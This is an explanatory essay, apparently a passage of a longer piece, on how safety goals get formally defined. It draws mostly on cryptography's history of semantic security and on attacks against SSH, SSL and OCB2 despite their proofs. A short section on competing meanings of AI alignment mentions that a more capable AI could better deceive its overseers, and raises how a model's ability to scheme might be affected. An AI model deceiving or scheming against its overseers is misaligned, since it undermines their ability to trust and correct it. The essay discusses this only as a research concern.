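The wish for a manageable problem can affect what people define, as it did with entity authentication. Rogaway and Bellare wanted to understand Kerberos, which helps two parties get a shared key from a third, but found it too complicated, so they turned to a simpler problem with two parties. Much of their first paper was about entity authentication, the better-known problem at the time, which Rogaway found nearly pointless even while he was working on it. He complains that the pointlessness of a goal doesn't bother people nearly as much as it should. But the paper also defined how two parties can agree on a key, and researchers later used its model to analyse Kerberos and the protocols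 that protect web traffic. Waiting for a more worthwhile goal might have delayed that work.

In each of these cases, cryptographers fixed the problem with another definition. Rogaway's experience is a good reason to distrust the first definition a field adopts, but he still thinks people should formalize a complex problem before trying to solve it.

### Competing meanings of alignment

The word "alignment" may cover too many goals for a single early definition. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three:

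- Task reliability: the AI does what its developers or users want.
- Social judiciousness: the AI doesn't cause or worsen harmful trends in society.
- Takeover avoidance: the AI doesn't optimize for undesirable effects in the world, as a very capable system with the wrong goals might.

They argue that progress on one of these can be harmful to another. A chatbot that makes fewer false statements will misinform fewer people. But people worried about takeover may object to making AI more competent without specific precautions, since a system that understands its situation better could be better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, a recommendation system that gets as many clicks as possible may do exactly what its developers want while addicting its users.

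One objection is that the three goals rarely conflict in practice. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński agree that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several at once, but they have found no good argument that the goals agree in general. They haven't measured the conflict either, and they leave how reducing hallucinations affects a model's ability to scheme to future research. They also claim that no single ideal could unify the three goals if the same intervention can help one and harm another. That doesn't seem to follow, since a drug can help the heart and harm the liver even though both are part of health.

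They want researchers to say exactly what they are trying to align and with what, and to use narrower terms for what they measure. This would mean giving up on a single definition of alignment for now and writing several more modest ones.

### The cost of staying informal

Informal arguments are hard to refute because people can change what they mean by a word when someone objects. Shimi describes arguments that are trivially right or trivially wrong depending on how people understand the terms. Rogaway blames a good deal of unproductive discussion in cryptography on "muddled, definitionless speech".

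Shimi's measure of goal-directedness is also evidence for this reply. Shimi had written down a formula, and without it Wentworth could not have shown that adding a constant changed the score. If Shimi had just said that a goal should explain a system's behaviour, most people would have agreed and nobody would have learned anything. His mistake was to treat the formula as nearly finished, and he could have avoided that while still writing one.

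People have continued to formalize goal-directedness since then. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure for Markov decision processes and causal models, and algorithms to compute it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) still found conceptual and technical problems with attempts to formalize goals, including how to distinguish having a goal from merely being able to achieve it.

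Shimi wrote this advice for people who, like him, come from mathematics or computer science and use equations too soon. He thinks the advice could do the most harm to people from philosophy and the social sciences (except economics), who are often already suspicious of formal models, and he encourages them to build more of them.

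## Can a safety goal be defined exactly? Semantic security in cryptography

Keeping a message secret is probably the safety goal people have defined most successfully, but the obvious definitions don't work. Albrecht's lecture slides, *Definitions!*, show several failures. Suppose we call a cipher secure if nobody who sees its output can learn the key. A cipher that ignores the key and outputs the message unchanged trivially meets this definition. If we require instead that nobody can learn the message, a cipher could scramble the first half and leave the second half readable. Requiring that nobody can learn anything about the message is too strict, because the output still shows how long the message was.

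### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave an exact definition in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He considered an eavesdropper with unlimited time who already has some idea of what the message might be. Encryption has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted message, or ciphertext, doesn't change the probability of any possible message:

$$\Pr[\text{message is } m \mid \text{ciphertext is } c] = \Pr[\text{message is } m].$$

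The one-time pad achieves this. Suppose Alice sends a single bit, and the eavesdropper thinks it is 90% likely to be 1. Alice flips the bit if a random key bit is 1 and leaves it alone otherwise. If the eavesdropper sees a 0, either the message was 1 and Alice flipped it, which has probability 45%, or it was 0 and she didn't, which has probability 5%. The message is still nine times as likely to be 1, so the eavesdropper has learned nothing.

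Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. If the message has 100 bits and the key has 99, the eavesdropper can decrypt the ciphertext with all $2^{99}$ keys. This gives at most $2^{99}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible messages, so the eavesdropper can rule out the rest. Alice also needs a new key for each message. If she uses the same key twice, the eavesdropper can compare the two ciphertexts and see exactly where the messages differ.

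### Why "hard to invert" is too weak

Two strangers who want to communicate privately usually don't share a key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that each person publish a function for encrypting messages. Anyone could compute it, but reversing it would be impractical without a secret called the trapdoor. Such a system can't provide perfect secrecy, since an eavesdropper with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message and look for a match. People therefore needed a definition of security against eavesdroppers with limited time, and "the function is hard to invert" seemed a natural choice.

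*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) compares this kind of protection to covering your face with a handkerchief. Your mother would still recognize you, and a stranger could still see your height and hair colour. Similarly, a function can be hard to invert in general but easy to invert on the messages people send, or it can reveal a lot about a message without revealing all of it.

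The problem is easy to see in RSA, the best-known function of this kind, which raises the message to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number $N$. Suppose $N$ is 77, the power is 7, and Bob writes "yes" as 2 and "no" as 3. "Yes" then always encrypts to 51 and "no" to 31. Since the function is public, an eavesdropper who sees 51 can encrypt both answers herself and compare, without inverting anything. A real $N$ has hundreds of digits, but this doesn't help if there are only two messages to try.

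The same thing happens whenever encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same message always gives the same ciphertext. Even without a public function, an eavesdropper can tell when someone repeats a message. In Albrecht's example, Bob asks Alice whether she likes pizza, and she sends back an encrypted "yes, definitely". He then asks whether she wants to commit all the crimes, and she sends the same string again, which reveals that she gave the same answer.

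Hiding a single bit inside a longer message may not help either, because some functions that are apparently hard to invert still reveal a particular bit. For example, a function can turn $x$ into the remainder of $g^x$ after dividing by $p$, where $p$ is a large prime and $g$ is a suitable number. Nobody knows a fast general way to recover $x$, but anyone can find out whether it is even by raising the result to the power $(p-1)/2$ and dividing by $p$ again. The remainder is 1 if $x$ is even and $p-1$ if it is odd. One suggestion was to put the secret bit at a random position in a 100-bit number and use the first seven bits to give the position. But a function could reveal those seven bits and one of the other 93 and still be hard to invert, so an eavesdropper could guess the secret correctly slightly more than half the time.

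Michael Rabin had even proved a theorem that seemed to settle the matter. He proposed encrypting a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after dividing by $N$, and he proved that anyone who could undo this for a reasonable fraction of numbers could also factor $N$. His proof uses a hypothetical box that finds square roots. Suppose $N$ is 77, and we choose 3 at random and give the box its square, 9. Modulo 77 (counting only remainders after dividing by 77), 9 has four square roots: 3, 25, 52 and 74. The box receives only the 9, so its answer can't depend on which root we chose, and half the time it returns 25 or 52. If it returns 52, we subtract 3 and get 49, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

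The theorem is correct, but Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that it is about random numbers. A box that only works when one of the roots is an English sentence could be used to read everybody's mail, but would be useless for factoring. If we give it the square of a random number, none of the roots will be a sentence, and if we give it the square of a sentence, it will return the sentence we already had. Rabin's proof therefore doesn't establish that the messages people most want to protect are secure.

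### Poker by telephone

Goldwasser and Micali wanted a stronger definition partly because they were working on a problem posed by Robert Floyd, who had asked whether two people could play a fair game of poker over the telephone, with no physical cards and no trusted dealer. Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of RSA, had suggested encrypting the cards, but Richard Lipton noticed that their method leaked a bit of information about each one. A player who can tell red cards from black ones has a big advantage, even if she can't identify any card. A fair game therefore requires encryption that hides every partial fact about a message, including facts the designer hasn't thought of.

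The 1982 paper defined this in terms of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answer to a question about the message, such as "is the card black?", is yes with probability $p \geq 1/2$. Anyone can be right with probability $p$ by always guessing yes. Encryption is secure if no eavesdropper with limited time can do noticeably better by looking at the ciphertext, whatever question she chooses, as long as its answer is easy to compute from the message. The paper's proof assumed that all messages were equally likely.

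Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, removed these restrictions and introduced the name semantic security. The idea is that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, she can also compute without it. More precisely, let $f$ be any function of the message, such as its third letter or the number of times it mentions a certain person. For every efficient eavesdropper $A$ and every distribution of messages,

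$$\Pr[A(\text{ciphertext}) = f(\text{message})] \le \max_v \Pr[f(\text{message}) = v] + \text{a negligible amount}.$$

The maximum is the success rate of someone who always guesses the most likely value. If 95% of a clinic's test results are negative, an eavesdropper who always guesses "negative" will be right 95% of the time, and no encryption can prevent that. The definition only requires that the ciphertext not help her do better. This is Shannon's condition, except that the eavesdropper's computing power is limited and the key need not be enormous.

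The eavesdropper may choose $f$ after seeing the public encryption function. A deterministic encryption function always reveals some fact about the message, even if only whether the message's ciphertext is an even number, and the eavesdropper could choose that fact as $f$. Letting the eavesdropper choose $f$ also means designers don't have to list the facts they want to protect, which they would almost certainly do badly.

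*Psst—It's The Definition*, a draft blog post about Goldwasser and Micali's Turing Award, attributes the success of this approach to a change of question. People had tried to define a secret, but any string can be one. Goldwasser and Micali instead asked whether seeing the ciphertext lets someone do anything she couldn't do before.

### The indistinguishability game

Semantic security is awkward to prove directly because it refers to every function and every distribution of messages. The 1984 paper therefore contains another definition, which it calls polynomial security and most people now call indistinguishability. The adversary knows the public encryption function and chooses two messages of the same length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. Someone else flips a coin to choose a bit $b$, encrypts $m_b$, and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary then guesses $b$. Its advantage is

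$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{guesses 1} \mid b = 1] - \Pr[\text{guesses 1} \mid b = 0]\bigr|,$$

and the encryption is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible.

The definition requires the messages to have the same length to deal with the problem Albrecht's students run into. The length leaks anyway, so learning it doesn't count as a successful attack. This leak can still cause trouble, as in Albrecht's example of compressing a message before encrypting it. A page that repeats one letter compresses to almost nothing, while a page of ordinary text doesn't, so the length of the ciphertext reveals something about the content. The encryption still meets the definition, but the combination of compression and encryption doesn't.

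It isn't obvious that the two definitions are equivalent, but it's easy to show that semantic security implies security in the game. Suppose an adversary can win the game with two particular messages. Take the case where these are the only possible messages and both are equally likely, and let $f$ be 0 for one and 1 for the other. The adversary can guess $f$ from the ciphertext more than half the time, so the encryption isn't semantically secure.

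For the other direction, Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, give a short proof. Suppose an eavesdropper can guess $f$ with probability 70%, when the best guess without the ciphertext is right 60% of the time. We draw two messages independently, receive an encryption of one of them, and run the eavesdropper on it. If its answer matches $f$ of only one message, we choose that message. If it matches both or neither, we flip a coin. The answer matches the encrypted message 70% of the time. It matches the other message at most 60% of the time, because the eavesdropper has seen nothing that depends on it. Our chance of being right is therefore at least

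$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70 - 0.60) = 0.55,$$

which means an advantage of 0.1. This is an average over pairs of messages, so at least one pair must do this well, and an adversary that chooses that pair wins the game.

Goldwasser and Micali had already proved this direction in 1984, with a longer proof. Micali, Charles Rackoff and Robert Sloan proved a little later that semantic security implies indistinguishability, though *Psst—It's The Definition* credits Goldwasser and Micali with both directions. The three researchers also showed that both definitions were equivalent to one by Andrew Yao, based on whether seeing the ciphertext would help anyone describe the message in fewer bits. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, calls the three definitions "very different".

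Dodis and Ruhl's proof is shorter partly because they changed the definition. They only consider functions whose value someone can check efficiently if given the message, and they question whether a guess would help an adversary who couldn't confirm it. Goldwasser and Micali had written in 1982 that understanding a message is dangerous even without being able to prove what it says. A spy who is fairly sure of tomorrow's plan, for example, can act on it without proof. But the change is milder than Dodis and Ruhl's explanation suggests, because the check can use the message, and almost any fact a spy might want passes it. The change also gives a tighter bound. If an eavesdropper gains one part in a thousand from the ciphertext, the new proof gives an adversary that beats a coin flip by one part in two thousand, compared with about one in a million in the original proof.

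In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?*, Lipton (2010) argues that when very different definitions turn out to be equivalent, this is good evidence that they are right. The equivalence is reassuring here, since three mistaken accounts of "reveals nothing" would be unlikely to agree. But all three assume an eavesdropper who only listens, so their agreement is evidence that they have the right goal, not that they have the right threat model.

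### A scheme that meets the definition

A definition that nothing can satisfy isn't much use, so Goldwasser and Micali also needed a scheme. Theirs encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver chooses two large primes, keeps them secret, and publishes their product $N$ along with a number $y$ that isn't a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a bit $b$, the sender picks a random number $r$ that shares no factor with $N$ and computes

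$$c = y^b r^2 \bmod N.$$

A 0 therefore becomes a random square, and a 1 becomes a random square multiplied by $y$.

Take $N = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and $y = 6$. If $r$ is 2, the bit 0 encrypts to 4 and the bit 1 encrypts to $6 \times 4 = 24$. If $r$ is 3, they encrypt to 9 and 54. Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts, so encrypting "yes" and comparing no longer works. A match would confirm the guess, but a realistic $N$ allows so many ciphertexts that a match will practically never happen.

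The receiver can decrypt because squares are easy to recognize modulo a prime. A number is a square modulo 7 if its cube leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 (for a general prime $p$, we use the power $(p-1)/2$ instead of the cube). The cube of the ciphertext 4 is 64, which leaves 1, so 4 is a square and the bit is 0. The ciphertext 24 leaves 3, and the cube of 3 is 27, which leaves 6, so 24 isn't a square and the bit is 1.

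An eavesdropper who doesn't know the factors has no such test. She can calculate the Jacobi symbol, which is $+1$ if a number is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither, and $-1$ if it is a square modulo only one. The number $y$ must not be a square modulo either prime, so that every ciphertext has the symbol $+1$ and the symbol doesn't help her. If $y$ were a square modulo 7 but not modulo 11, anyone could read every message by calculating the symbol.

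Goldwasser and Micali had to assume that telling squares from non-squares without the factors is hard. Gauss had discussed the problem in 1801, and nobody had found an efficient method since. Under this assumption, they proved that the scheme is secure for messages of any length. To see why, suppose an adversary outputs 1 for 30% of the encryptions of 000 and 60% of the encryptions of 111. Changing 000 to 111 one bit at a time, through 100 and 110, takes three steps, so at least one step must raise the rate by 10 percentage points or more. We take the two messages on either side of that step, put the number we want to test in the position where they differ, and encrypt the other two bits ourselves. The adversary's output then gives us a hint about whether our number is a square.

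Suppose the resulting test is right only 51% of the time, because it labels 60% of squares and 58% of non-squares as "square". We can multiply our number by a random square, which disguises it without changing whether it is a square, and run the test again. After tens of thousands of repetitions, we can tell whether the test labels our number "square" 60% or 58% of the time, and therefore whether it is a square. Anyone who could break the encryption even slightly could therefore decide almost with certainty whether any number is a square, which we assumed to be hard.

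The scheme also made it possible to play poker. Bob writes each card as six bits, encrypts each card with its own $N$, and publishes the shuffled deck. To draw a card, Alice needs the factors of its $N$, but Bob mustn't find out which card she has drawn. For every card, they generate a random number that only Alice can see, and she sends Bob its square. Suppose her number is 3 and $N$ is 77, so she sends 9. The roots 3 and 74 have the Jacobi symbol $-1$, while 25 and 52 have $+1$. Alice names a symbol, and Bob returns a root that has it. If she wants the card, she names the symbol her number doesn't have, gets 25 or 52, and finds the factors as in Rabin's argument. Otherwise, she names the symbol of her own number and learns nothing new. Bob can't tell which she did, because he doesn't know which root she started with. After the game, both players reveal their factors and check that nobody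 cheated.

The 1982 paper proves security for only part of the poker game, though its title might suggest more. It shows that when the players publish their decks, neither can answer a yes-or-no question about a single card with even a 1% advantage. Goldwasser and Micali left the proof for the rest of the game to a later version.

### What the definition changed

No deterministic public-key scheme can meet the new definition. The adversary can encrypt both of its messages and see which result matches the ciphertext it was given, so its advantage is 1. The definition therefore ruled out RSA and Rabin's scheme as their inventors had described them, even though nobody knew how to invert either one. Rogaway notes that practitioners silently absorbed the idea that public-key encryption has to be randomized.

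The definition is arguably too strict in some cases. If Alice only encrypts long random strings, such as keys for another cipher, an eavesdropper can't try them all, and deterministic encryption may do no harm. But Alice would have to be sure that nobody would ever use the same function to send a yes or a no. She doesn't have to predict this if the definition covers every distribution of messages.

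The first scheme to meet the definition made messages much longer. With an $N$ of 2,048 bits, every bit of the message becomes 2,048 bits of ciphertext, so a one-kilobyte note grows to two megabytes. In *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, Blum and Goldwasser met the same definition, assuming that factoring is hard, with a scheme that compares favourably with RSA in both speed and size. Because the definition doesn't mention squares or bits, they could replace the whole mechanism and still know that they were solving the same problem.

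The definition also influenced work beyond encryption. *How to Play Any Mental Game*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, generalized the poker result to any game with any number of players, provided that most of them are honest. The idea that someone has learned nothing if she could have produced the same result alone became the basis of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a person that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Rogaway estimated in 2004 that about half the papers at cryptography's leading conferences followed the pattern of definition, scheme and proof. He also warns that this history is too simple, because others were developing similar ideas at the time.

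### Attackers who do more than listen

The original definition covers an adversary who eavesdrops and computes. Real attackers can also alter messages, or send their own and see how the receiver reacts. The Goldwasser-Micali scheme is very weak against such attackers. Suppose an attacker intercepts the ciphertext 24, which encrypts a 1, and multiplies it by 4. The result modulo 77 is 19, which also encrypts a 1. If she can get the receiver to decrypt 19, perhaps because it looks like a new message, she learns the bit that 24 encrypts.

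Chosen-ciphertext security rules this out. The game is the same as before, except that the adversary can also request the decryption of any ciphertext other than the one it is trying to identify. Without this exception, the adversary would always win. The definition treats 19 and 24 as different ciphertexts even though they contain the same bit, so the adversary can use the trick above to win every time, and the scheme fails.

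An attacker can also do damage without decrypting anything. Multiplying 24 by $y = 6$ gives 67 modulo 77, which is an encryption of 0. So anyone can flip an encrypted bit without knowing what it is. If the bit is Bob's vote in an election, an opponent can copy his ciphertext, flip it, and submit it as her own, which cancels his vote even though she doesn't know how he voted.

Semantic security doesn't rule this out, because the attacker has learned nothing about the message. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor therefore introduced non-malleability in 1991. The adversary sees an encryption of $m$ and tries to produce a different ciphertext whose message $m'$ is related to $m$, such as its opposite or $m+1$. The encryption is non-malleable if, for every easily checked relation, the adversary succeeds hardly more often than it would without seeing the encryption of $m$.

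Encryption with chosen-ciphertext security must also be non-malleable. If an adversary could turn the ciphertext in the game into one with a related message, it could ask for the decryption of the new ciphertext and work out which message was in the original. Non-malleable encryption also has chosen-ciphertext security, provided that the adversary in the non-malleability game can ask for decryptions.

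Lipton describes a cycle in which cryptographers write a definition of security that sounds right, find that it lacks the exact property they wanted, and replace it. The first definition was clearly narrower than the informal wish that "nobody should be able to interfere with my message". A reader who saw only that the scheme was provably secure could have used it to collect votes, even though the proof did not rule out all interference with them.

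But Goldwasser and Micali knew this, and on the last page of their 1982 paper they warn that an adversary might change other people's messages, communicate as an ordinary user, or use the decoding equipment. They state that the scheme isn't secure against any of these. Later that year, they and Po Tong published a modified system to deal with chosen-ciphertext attacks. They could describe what was missing because they had stated their threat model exactly. With a vaguer definition, people might have argued for years about whether flipping a vote counts as breaking a cipher.

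The repair also kept most of the original definition. The adversary in the chosen-ciphertext game still chooses two messages and tries to tell which one's encryption it has received, and cryptographers measure its advantage in the same way. The only difference is that it can now ask for decryptions. Rogaway thinks this is typical of good definitions.

The earlier definition is still useful. Albrecht gives an argument for the case where sender and receiver share a secret key. Suppose their encryption satisfies the original indistinguishability game, and nobody else can produce a new ciphertext that the receiver will accept, which is the authenticity half of authenticated encryption. Then an adversary gains little from being able to request decryptions. If it submits a ciphertext that the sender made from a message the adversary chose, it already knows the answer, and if it submits one it made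 up, the receiver will almost certainly reject it. Designers can therefore achieve the stronger goal by proving the weaker one and adding a secure authentication tag.

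## Does a proof protect the real system? Attacks on cryptography proved secure

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme met its definition of security, but an attacker could still flip an encrypted vote. The two had warned readers about such attacks. Cryptographers have since broken several other systems that came with proofs. The mistake was sometimes in the definition and sometimes in the model or the proof. In one famous case, the designers hadn't used a good definition that already existed.

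### Key exchange

Bellare and Rogaway's definitions of key exchange contained ordinary mistakes. In their game, the adversary receives a candidate key for one conversation, or session, and must tell whether it is real or random. The adversary controls the network, so it can read, change, delay and invent messages, and it can also ask for the keys of other sessions. The 1995 version required the adversary to make this test its last move, and Charles Rackoff's counterexample showed that this rule was a mistake.

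Suppose that in an otherwise good protocol, once Alice and Bob have agreed on a key, either of them will send the second half of it to anyone who sends them the first half. This protocol satisfies the 1995 definition, because the adversary can't guess the first half in advance and can't send anything after seeing the candidate key. But an application might use the first half as a public label for the conversation, and then anyone could get the second half. The protocol fails, as it should, if the definition lets the adversary continue after receiving the candidate key, because the adversary can then send in the candidate's first half and compare the reply with its second half.

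Deciding which sessions belong together took longer. Alice and Bob hold the same key, so the definition has to identify Bob as Alice's partner and stop the adversary from winning just by asking for his copy and comparing. Bellare and Rogaway's first paper counted two sessions as partners if each had received what the other sent, except perhaps for the last message. This worked, but Rogaway thought it depended on something irrelevant. For example, if the adversary flips a bit that Bob's software ignores, the two records of the messages no longer match, even though the keys do. The adversary can then ask for Bob's copy and win, so a good protocol fails to meet the definition.

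In 1995 they required only that some rule for pairing up sessions exist. Rogaway regretted this almost immediately, because the rule was hard to explain and use. They later switched to explicit session identifiers, an idea that came up in discussions with Rackoff and another colleague. In every version, the adversary tries to tell a real key from a random one.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked the RSA encryption in SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic at the time. The format SSL used for RSA had never been proved secure, so no proof failed. Cryptographers already had a suitable definition, chosen-ciphertext security, which lets the adversary ask for decryptions. But a real server wouldn't decrypt messages for a stranger, and Goldreich (2006) recalls in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that people once considered such attacks contrived.

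Many SSL servers helped attackers almost as much by reporting an error when a decrypted message didn't begin with the two bytes required by the format. RSA also lets anyone multiply a hidden message by a number of their choice without decrypting it. An attacker could record a ciphertext, send the server many altered versions, and learn from the errors which ones decrypted to messages beginning with the right bytes. After about a million attempts, she could work out the original message, which in SSL was the secret that both sides used to make their keys.

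The definition gave the adversary powers that had seemed excessive, and because of them it covered an attack that the definition's inventors hadn't specifically thought of. The next version of the RSA standard recommended OAEP, a format that Bellare and Rogaway had designed in 1994 with chosen-ciphertext attacks in mind. The definition was about seven years old when that version came out, so the delay was in persuading people to use it.

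### What the SSH proofs left out

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) found that SSH's encryption was theoretically insecure as specified, and proved that several slightly modified versions were secure. *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack that worked on SSH and would have worked at least as well on one of the modified versions that had been proved secure.

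Each SSH packet begins with its own encrypted length. The receiver has to decrypt the length to know when the packet is complete, and it can check the authentication tag only after the whole packet arrives. An attacker can therefore take an encrypted block from earlier in the conversation and send it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block, treats its first 32 bits as a length, and waits for that much data. The attacker sends data a little at a time and counts how much it takes before the server reports a bad tag. This count reveals the value the server read as the length, which gives the attacker 32 bits of the original message.

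OpenSSH, the most popular implementation, rejected implausible lengths, so the attack would recover 32 bits only about once in 260,000 attempts, and each attempt ended the connection. A version that recovered 14 bits worked about once in 16,000 attempts. When Albrecht and colleagues tried an unmodified server, they recovered 14 bits several times but never 32. The danger was greatest for programs that reconnect automatically and send the same password each time.

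The 2002 model treated decryption as a single step, in which the receiver gets a complete packet and returns either a message or an error. It had no length field and no way to deliver part of a packet, so an attacker had nothing to count. According to Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), every model of symmetric encryption before 2009 left out partial delivery.

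Some obvious repairs would have failed. Removing the length check would have made the attack work every time. Encrypting the message first and then computing the tag from the ciphertext, which theorists knew to be generally secure, wouldn't have helped either while the length was encrypted. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) extended the model to cover how SSH really decrypts, and proved that SSH was secure with counter mode, another of the variants from 2002.

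Many servers remained vulnerable after the theory had been fixed. The 2016 paper reports that in late 2015, about 131,000 servers running OpenSSH and 886,000 running a smaller implementation called Dropbear were still vulnerable to some form of the 2009 attack. It also describes a related timing attack that OpenSSH's own repair allowed.

The same paper proved the security of several newer modes, including ChaCha20-Poly1305, which had just become OpenSSH's default. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker could still delete packets from the beginning of a conversation without either side noticing.

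Both sides of an SSH connection number their packets. They don't send the numbers, but they use them to compute the tags, so if someone deletes a packet, the next tag should be wrong. However, the numbering began before the encryption did, and SSH didn't reset it. Suppose the server's first encrypted packet is number 3. Before encryption starts, the attacker inserts a message that SSH ignores, so the client expects number 4. The attacker then deletes packet 3, and the client accepts packet 4.

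The deleted packet may be the one in which the server lists the features it supports. Deleting it doesn't let the attacker read anything, but it could turn off a new protection against eavesdroppers who study the timing of keystrokes. About 72% of the SSH servers on the internet supported a vulnerable mode.

The proofs assumed that both counters started at zero. Bäumer and colleagues traced this assumption back to the 2002 paper, so it had lasted 21 years. A reader of the 2016 paper could hardly have spotted it, because the relevant pseudocode was in a separate document. But the general problem was known by 2015, when Cédric Fournet described a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, SSL's successor. The designers of TLS 1.3 went back to resetting the counters.

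Some of the vulnerable modes were added to SSH after the 2009 attack, partly to improve on the old ones. The old modes resisted Terrapin because they carry over other information from packet to packet that the attacker can't adjust, such as the last block of ciphertext. If a packet disappears, the next one decrypts to nonsense, which doesn't match the tag the sender computed from the original message.

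*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) adds the missing feature to the model by letting the adversary set the counters before the encrypted conversation begins. Of the eight modes examined, four, including ChaCha20-Poly1305, fail even if the adversary sees only ciphertexts. AES-GCM is secure even if the adversary chooses the messages, because it uses a separate counter that the adversary can't set. The original mode, which the 2009 attack had broken, is secure if the adversary only knows the messages, but the paper presents a new attack for an adversary who can choose them.

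Schwenk and colleagues could call that mode secure because they deliberately left secrecy out of their definition. They wanted to know which modes resist Terrapin, and a definition that included secrecy would have rejected this one for a different reason. They also left out the programs that use SSH. In some of the modes that fail their definition, deleting a packet garbles the next one, and the program that receives it will often stop. Someone choosing a mode therefore needs to know more than whether it meets this definition.

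By February 2024, 28 vendors had released a countermeasure that OpenSSH proposed. It resets the counters if both sides of a connection support it, so the assumption from 2002 is now true when both programs are up to date.

### OCB2

The security proof for OCB2 was wrong, although the definition it used was right. Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a very fast form of authenticated encryption, with a proof that it met the usual definition, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can forge another.

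OCB2 combines each block $M$ of a message with a secret mask $\Delta$ before applying a blockcipher $E$. In some places it then combines the result with the mask again. The two operations are

$$E(M \oplus \Delta) \quad \text{and} \quad E(M \oplus \Delta) \oplus \Delta,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ. If an attacker gets both results for the same $M$ and $\Delta$, she can combine them, and everything cancels except the mask. Rogaway knew this, and his paper included a rule against using both operations on the same input. What he and everyone else missed was that an attacker could make the receiver break the rule by sending a specially constructed ciphertext. The theorem about the two operations was true, but the proof for OCB2 applied it where its conditions didn't hold.

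Inoue and Minematsu had been rereading the proof for educational purposes when they found a small gap. They tried to repair it because they believed OCB2 was secure. Less than three weeks after they announced the attack, other cryptographers had extended it to recover entire messages. One extra $\oplus$ per message fixes OCB2, but the fixed version doesn't work with existing software, and the committee responsible for the standard told people to stop using OCB2. The attacks don't work on the versions Rogaway designed before and after OCB2. Bernstein (2018), another cryptographer, called the story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had recommended the later version for years.

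A gap in a proof doesn't always lead to an attack. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof for OAEP, and others soon proved that OAEP was secure with RSA, which is how people use it. Checking every step by computer might have caught the mistake in OCB2's proof, but it would not have caught the false assumption about SSH's counters.

### The argument over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes think the phrase "provable security" misleads people. In a 2006 article they criticized several well-known results and argued that the pure mathematician's habit of stating and proving theorems often does little for cryptography. Goldreich wrote an angry reply calling these claims "utterly wrong". He dislikes the phrase too, but his objection is that "provable" adds nothing, because a scientist shouldn't claim that a system is secure without a proof.

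Goldreich argues that cryptography needs proofs more than other fields do, because adversaries look for situations the designer didn't expect. A designer can't rely on intuition about what usually happens, since "the intuition that really counts is the one of the adversary". When a scheme with a proof fails, Goldreich blames the definition of security used in the proof. Some people had proved their ciphers secure under inadequate definitions, such as one requiring only that nobody could recover the key, and critics blamed the proofs when attackers broke these ciphers.

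This answer works well for key exchange and the first SSH attack, where the theorems were about the wrong game or an incomplete model. It is less help to an administrator who chose a mode because it came with a proof and couldn't have known what the model omitted. It also doesn't fit OCB2, whose definition was fine. Goldreich says that mistakes are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully. Inoue and Minematsu found the mistake in OCB2 that way, but it took 14 years. Goldreich adds that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and proofs, which is plausible, but he gives no figures.

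Rackoff found his counterexample soon after the definition appeared, but it took seven years for the problem with SSH's length field to be found and 21 for the one with its counters. The mistakes that took longest to find were in places few people had reason to check, such as a technical condition in a long proof or the starting value of a counter. There may well be other mistakes that nobody has found.

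In most repairs, cryptographers kept the same kind of game and gave the adversary another power or changed a few operations. Rogaway describes what design was like without definitions in his account of a play about the authentication system Kerberos. A developer called Athena keeps proposing protocols and her friend Euripides keeps breaking them, until he has no more complaints and the result is Kerberos. The history of SSH is uncomfortably similar. But after each attack on SSH, people could identify which assumption had failed and test all the other modes without that assumption, which Athena could not do.

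The argument resumed in 2012 over HMAC, a common way of making authentication tags. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes Koblitz and Menezes as saying that Bellare's proof had a "fundamental flaw", and that without the flaw its guarantee was "of little value in practice". Yehuda Lindell answered that there was no flaw and that they had misunderstood the model. In that model, the adversary can start with any helpful information that exists, even if nobody knows how to find it. Lindell's answer addresses the first complaint but not the second, since a correct proof can still guarantee too little to be useful.

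### Random oracles

Cryptographers also disagree about proofs, such as OAEP's, that use a random oracle. This is an imaginary function that anyone, including the adversary, can query, and it returns an independent random output for each new input. The designer proves a protocol secure with the oracle, then replaces the oracle with an ordinary hash function, which is not random. Bellare and Rogaway popularized this method because it often leads to simpler and faster protocols.

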